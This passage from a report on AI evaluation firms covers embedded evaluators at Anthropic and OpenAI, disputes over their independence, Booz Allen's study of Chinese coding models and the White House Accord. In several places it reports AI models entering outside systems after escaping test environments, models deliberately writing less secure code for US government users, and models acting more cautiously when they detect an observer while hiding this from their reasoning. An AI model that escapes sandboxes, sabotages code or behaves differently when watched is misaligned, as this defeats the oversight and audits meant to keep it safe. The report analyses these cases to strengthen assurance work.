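Chakraborty does not appear to be involved in the agreement. Anthropic names Faculty as the lead, and his known duties concern clients, partners and Accenture's own strategy.

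Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's "expect". The investment could cover staff, tools and research, and is not a fee for evaluating Claude. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the news.

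Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, and no settled way to fund them. Of these gaps, the lack of reporting standards probably matters most to outsiders, because an evaluator with complete access could find a serious fault and tell only Anthropic's managers.

### The dispute over independence

Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources but is funding the work directly because neither exists yet. This defence is fair, though limited. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and waiting for a public fund could have meant having no embedded evaluators.

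Accenture's other business with Anthropic is harder to defend. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The two companies agreed to co-invest in a Claude centre inside Accenture, where they would design new products together. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software.

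If Faculty's testers found that prompts could easily bypass a new Claude model's safeguards, an honest report would embarrass the company that pays them and worry the clients to whom their colleagues are selling Claude. It might also require Accenture to rethink software it has already built. The testers may be scrupulous enough to publish anyway, but an outsider could not know that. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to be independent, but embedded evaluators have no equivalent rule.

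Accenture began as the consulting arm of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after failing to stop the fraud at Enron, an energy company. Accenture had separated from Andersen by then and had no part in the scandal. Andersen had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit, and the case is a large part of why auditors now face limits on what else they can sell to the companies they audit.

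On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) does not name Accenture, but one of its conditions is that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they evaluate. Accenture fails this condition on any ordinary reading. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Rumman Chowdhury, Accenture's former head of responsible AI.

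The letter's other conditions show how much an agreement of this kind has to settle:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company embeds several organisations, and lets them make their disagreements public.
- Evaluators can talk directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact them only through a time-limited process, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
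- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. The forum's test of independence is stricter. Accenture has more than 700,000 staff and could presumably survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may not be financially dependent, but the business is plainly significant. Operational dependence is harder to judge, because Accenture's programmers use Claude Code heavily.

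The stricter test is better because an evaluator could go easy on a client to keep a profitable partnership, even one it could survive losing. Anthropic's partial reply is that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and is also bringing in other evaluators. Accenture could help by publishing how it separates Faculty's testers from the staff who sell Claude, and by committing to release findings that Anthropic dislikes.

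Until then, Accenture's results will be most credible where others can repeat the tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If Accenture reports that a safeguard blocked 95% of attacks, another tester can try the same attacks, but readers would have only Accenture's word for a claim that Anthropic's managers take safety seriously.

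### Evaluators added since

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely,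 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. It used that right, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR said often had several plausible interpretations. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict its host.

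| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of organisation | Commercial consultancy | Non-profit |
| Who pays for its work | Anthropic | Donors |
| Other dealings with AI developers | Joint business group with Anthropic; largest user of Claude Code | Developers provide model access and usage credits |
| Published findings from inside Anthropic | None known | Assessment of 5 November 2026 |

Critics also question METR's independence. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations are closely tied to the AI industry through their donors and through staff who move between the two. Page Hedley, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and now runs the AI standards group Guidelight.

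The forum's letter recommends a standard called AEF-1 as a model for the terms of an evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of a founder who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and then evaluates the company while she offers him a well-paid job.

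His most troubling point is that an evaluator may be lenient in order to be invited back. Donations do not solve this, because METR still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building. But the criticism applies at least as much to Accenture, which could lose a profitable partnership as well as access. METR's funding is an advantage, though it gives METR less security than a public inspector with a legal right of entry would have.

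OpenAI has also begun to give outside evaluators access, signing agreements on 16 November with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI has not said what the evaluators can see, so it is unclear what "embedded" means in practice.

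### McKinsey and BCG

Steven Mills, a managing director and partner at BCG, was its chief AI ethics officer in 2025. Firms seldom announce changes to such titles, so a client may want to confirm that he still holds it. BCG helps companies set up responsible AI programmes, decide which uses are too risky, and test systems before launch. Its technology unit, BCG X, has released ARTKIT, a free toolkit for testing and red-teaming generative AI. Because the code is public, a client's staff or an outside tester can inspect the method and run it again.

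McKinsey has had no equally prominent head of responsible AI. Much of its AI work is done by QuantumBlack, a unit that builds AI systems for clients and advises them on managing the risks. Using one supplier for both may be convenient for a client, but the risk advice then comes from a firm with a stake in the system going ahead.

Both firms essentially sell advice. Either could test the hypothetical bank's loan model thoroughly, but the bank's managers could keep the findings private, and a regulator would have no formal conclusion to rely on. BCG would also face a similar objection if it wanted a role like Accenture's at Anthropic, because BCG and Anthropic have worked together since 2023 to bring Claude to BCG's clients.

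## Booz Allen's government work and the firms' advice on regulation

Booz Allen Hamilton's main client is the US government. It builds AI systems for federal agencies, tests models and advises on responsible AI, so when it recommends AI policies, it is advising its own customer. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and Booz Allen's website now offers them help with "responsible SI".

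### Who leads AI at Booz Allen

Eric Syphard probably runs AI at Booz Allen now. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, called him the firm's head of AI in September, and a colleague introduced him as senior vice president for AI in the webinar that accompanies Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. But Booz Allen's undated profile *John Larson* lists Larson, an executive vice president, as leader of the AI practice. He already held that post in 2023, according to a press release on Business Wire. Larson may have moved on, or he may be Syphard's superior. Booz Allen's *Eric Syphard* doesn't resolve this because it describes an earlier job in AI engineering. In July 2021, Steve Escaravage led the firm's analytics practice and AI services (Booz Allen, 2021).

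Who leads responsible AI at Booz Allen is less clear. Geoff Schaefer was head of responsible AI and chief AI ethics adviser, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Geoff Schaefer*, but he has left for Leidos, another government contractor. ExecutiveBiz's *Geoffrey Schaefer Named AI Strategy & Governance VP at Leidos* does not mention a successor, and Booz Allen's page on these services names no leader. The closest match is Megan Smith-Branch, whom SHRM's *Megan Smith-Branch* lists as the team's deputy lead. Two others have narrower jobs. Graham Gilmer's involves a 300-person team for defence clients, according to MCU Foundation's *Mr. Graham Gilmer*, and Rita Ismaylov's is governance for commercial clients, according to Global Data Innovation's *Rita Ismaylov*.

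| Person | Role at Booz Allen | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Syphard | Head of AI; senior vice president | September 2026 |
| John Larson | Leader of the AI practice; executive vice president | 2023, and an undated profile |
| Graham Gilmer | Leader of autonomy and AI, defence sector | Undated |
| Rita Ismaylov | Leader of AI governance, commercial practice | Undated |
| Megan Smith-Branch | Deputy lead, responsible AI | Undated |
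| Geoff Schaefer | Former head of responsible AI | Has left for Leidos |

### What it sells to agencies

Booz Allen's *Responsible SI, Quantified* offers agencies a strategy, staff training, continuing monitoring and an assessment that scores a system's ethical risk. A score could help an agency decide which systems to examine first. But scoring requires deciding how much weight to give a privacy problem relative to an unfair result, and Booz Allen does not explain there how it sets those weights.

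The assessment also sorts systems into the White House budget office's "rights and safety-impacting categories". The budget office replaced these with a single "high-impact" category in April 2025. An agency should ask Booz Allen whether it has updated its method as well as the category name.

Booz Allen also sells a governance platform jointly with Credo AI, a small company in which it has invested, as Defense Daily reported. It is therefore likely to favour that platform when agencies ask which governance software to buy.

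### A search engine for Pentagon policy

GAMECHANGER, a search engine for the Defense Department's policies, is an unusually well documented example of Booz Allen's government work. According to Brookings' *GAMECHANGER*, the idea came from Jacqueline Tame, a government employee who had seen counterterrorism planning suffer because people did not know which policies applied. She wanted officers in the field to be able to enter a mission's details and quickly learn what they were allowed to do.

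A small government team wrote code that found links between policy documents. The department's security rules stopped the team from moving the code onto a shared network or using common open-source tools, and the team concluded it needed a company. In early 2020 the department added the project to a data contract that Booz Allen already held. A joint team of 25 to 30 people built the tool on Booz Allen's systems, largely from policy documents that were already public. The tool used natural language processing, a type of AI that works with ordinary text. The programme received between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024.

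One developer called the result a "Google for DOD policies". It was less ambitious than Tame's original idea and probably safer, since a person still has to read the policy and decide what it means. The government staff also insisted on publishing the code, which Booz Allen had not done before in its work for the department, so outsiders can inspect how the tool works. Brookings credits the tool with making policies faster and easier to find, but this does not show that a search finds every rule that applies.

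### The test of Chinese models

GAMECHANGER was a building job. Booz Allen's 2026 study of Chinese models is much closer to assurance, and it led to a policy recommendation.

In May 2026 Booz Allen researchers compared four Chinese models (Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax) with one American model, Anthropic's Claude. They asked each model to write software, then scored the code for security flaws using code analysis, pattern matching and reviews by language models. They repeated the tasks with a prompt that mentioned a US government user or customer. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they ran the tests repeatedly, for a total of more than 2,800 trials and nearly 450,000 lines of code (Booz Allen, 2026).

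The Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned the US government, and Qwen did worst. Claude's code improved. The researchers also asked for help with tasks such as tracking Chinese ships, then replaced China with Russia. The Chinese models often refused the tasks involving China but did the ones involving Russia, which suggests they were not simply being cautious about military work. Booz Allen had no proof that anyone had planted the flaws.

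The Russian comparison was well designed. But Booz Allen also concluded that a model's country of origin affects its code, and one American model is too small a sample to support that conclusion. A European researcher objected that real users do not tell a model whom they work for. Booz Allen's team replied that ordinary developers often do, which is plausible, but it gave no figures.

Booz Allen recommends banning models that "cannot be proven trustworthy" from government systems and critical infrastructure, including the four it tested. It also wants the United States to invest in making American models the global default. Booz Allen published the study on 5 June and announced a partnership with OpenAI later that month, according to Lyons-Burt (2026), *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI*. The deal gives Booz Allen's engineers access to training and OpenAI's "roadmap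 insights". Booz Allen would benefit if agencies had to switch to American models, because it helps them install such models.

The government may still be right to keep these four models away from sensitive code. But the recommended standard, taken literally, would also exclude OpenAI's models, because nobody can yet prove that any large model is trustworthy. A better rule would be to run the same tests on every model an agency wants to use, including American ones, and publish the results.

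### The government's AI consortium

Most of the eight firms have also joined the government's work on measuring AI. In February 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Its five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, evaluations of what models can do, red-teaming, and safety and security. To join, an organisation described the expertise, data or tools it could contribute and signed a research agreement with NIST.

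Accenture, Booz Allen, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were among the founding members, but McKinsey and BCG do not appear to have been. Membership is weak evidence of the quality of a firm's audits, because NIST was looking for contributors and did not examine how well they check a client's AI.

AISIC membership has meant even less since June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the consortium's parent, the AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre evaluates models itself. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it assess early versions of theirs, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The consortium's current role is much less clear, so a firm that advertises its membership should say what it has contributed lately.

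### What the firms ask of governments

EY made its case to policymakers in *AI Assessments: Enhancing Confidence in AI*, a 2025 paper written with the accounting body ACCA. The paper divides assessments into three kinds. For the hypothetical bank, a governance assessment would examine who is responsible for the loan model and how they oversee it. A conformity assessment would check the model against lending law or a published standard, and a performance assessment would measure how often it gets decisions wrong.

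EY and ACCA want policymakers to consider whether such assessments should be voluntary or mandatory, and to define their purpose and criteria clearly. They also favour compatible standards across countries and support for increasing the number of competent assessors.

EY would earn money from nearly all of this. One way to allow for that is to ask whether the advice would still be good if the law barred EY from doing the work. The request for clear criteria easily passes this test, and such criteria would make it harder for any firm to sell a vague report.

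Mandatory assessments are harder to judge, since they would give firms like EY customers who have no choice. But the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that doesn't sell audits, made a similar recommendation in March 2024 after a public consultation on AI accountability. It said federal agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk AI where needed. EY's interest is a reason to read the details carefully, especially any rule about who may do the assessments, but it doesn't refute the general idea.

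Booz Allen's proposal does worse on the same test. The firm uses the finding that four models wrote insecure code to argue for a national effort to promote American models, and it would have less reason to do so if it did not supply AI to the government. The other firms' AI leaders have been less specific in public. Arnab Chakraborty of Accenture spoke to the Senate about jobs, not audits.

### The White House Accord

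The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises to required audits. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. **Internal controls:** the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack into systems.
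2. **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they find.
3. **An external check:** an independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **Board oversight:** an independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Accountants will find this familiar because it closely resembles the "three lines of defense" that Jennifer Kosar recommends to PwC's clients, with an outside auditor as the third line and a board committee above it.

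The risk of hacking is real. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from a test. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes this approach as self-regulation. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

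Nor did the Accord have any dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- **31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee.

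The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later. The auditors may also arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, each company will probably choose its own pass mark, as it can under ISO/IEC 42001.

Two days after the signing, EY published *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), which promotes independent assurance to businesses in general. In November it published a guide for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), which favours more active oversight by boards. Richard Jackson, EY's assurance AI leader, helped write both. More active boards would be a good thing, and they would also be more likely to buy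 EY's services.

None of the six companies appears to have named an auditor specifically for the Accord by early December. Some may not need to hire anyone new, because the third commitment allows an "evaluator". Anthropic could try to count METR or Accenture, which already evaluate its models, and OpenAI could cite the four assessors it signed up in November.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

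Whether Accenture would qualify depends on what "independent" means, and the Accord does not define it. Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap and points out that the Accord also does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with checks of very different quality. One might hire a strict assessor and give it wide access, while the other might pay the firm that designed its controls to look at a few of them.

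Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and outside review of the assessors' work. Reports should also state what the assessor left out, so that customers do not mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and certified KPMG International. Rules that favour accreditation would help it compete with non-profits such as METR. Desai also hopes that smaller developers will be able to afford assurance, which would give Schellman many more than six potential customers. Still, the gap exists regardless of Schellman's interests, and anyone can confirm it by reading the Accord.

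Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a related argument in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He says a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Sullivan is frank about the commercial motive, and his point is also a good argument for rules, because developers have little reason to pay for a thorough audit if nobody can tell it from a cheap one.

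If anything, Desai's remedy for conflicts of interest is too weak. She would have assessors disclose their commercial relationships and document how they manage them. Accenture could comply and still both evaluate and sell Claude, a combination that the AI Evaluator Forum's stricter condition rules out.

### What accountants and technical evaluators can each do

Suppose a developer says that its monitoring catches any model that tries to break out of a test environment. A technical evaluator can set up tasks designed to prompt escape attempts and count how many the monitoring misses. Few accountants could design such a test or recognise a new kind of attack.

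An accountant would look at the company, checking whether the monitoring covered every test environment from January to June, whether someone investigated each alert, and whether the fixes reached the people who needed them. Even a brilliant evaluator might never check whether the monitor was on throughout that period. Accountants are trained to choose samples, trace records back to their source, and notice when the documents they receive are incomplete.

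Accountants also have older and stricter rules on independence. Curi reports that METR has been criticized because one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier developers. This may well answer the criticism fully, but people had to argue about it after the investigation. Financial audit rules would normally bar an auditor whose spouse sits on the client's board, which settles the question before the work begins.

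Syphard told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance, and not how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their answers vary with the prompt. Booz Allen sells evaluations, but its own study is a fair example of the second problem.

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko's article on work by the non-profit AI lab Transluce, describes a more worrying version of the problem. In August 2026, Transluce's researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user seemed to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, so an evaluator may not notice.

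Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples do not help anticipate new problems. Both seem right, since samples of ordinary use would show how the model behaves now, while deliberate tests are better for finding out what it might do in new situations.

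Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. By that standard, few accounting firms or non-profits could audit a frontier developer on their own.

Joint work has begun on a smaller scale. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for agents, now offer a combined check. An accountant examines a company's controls in a SOC 2 report, and testers try to make its AI agents fail. The testers run new tests every quarter, which partly addresses the problem that an agent can change after it passes. However, the check is for companies that sell agents, and it would not show what happens while a developer trains a new frontier model.

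The six companies would do best to hire both kinds of assessor and have them share evidence. A developer that hires only an accounting firm by 31 December may learn that its staff follow every procedure, but not whether the model can get around those procedures.
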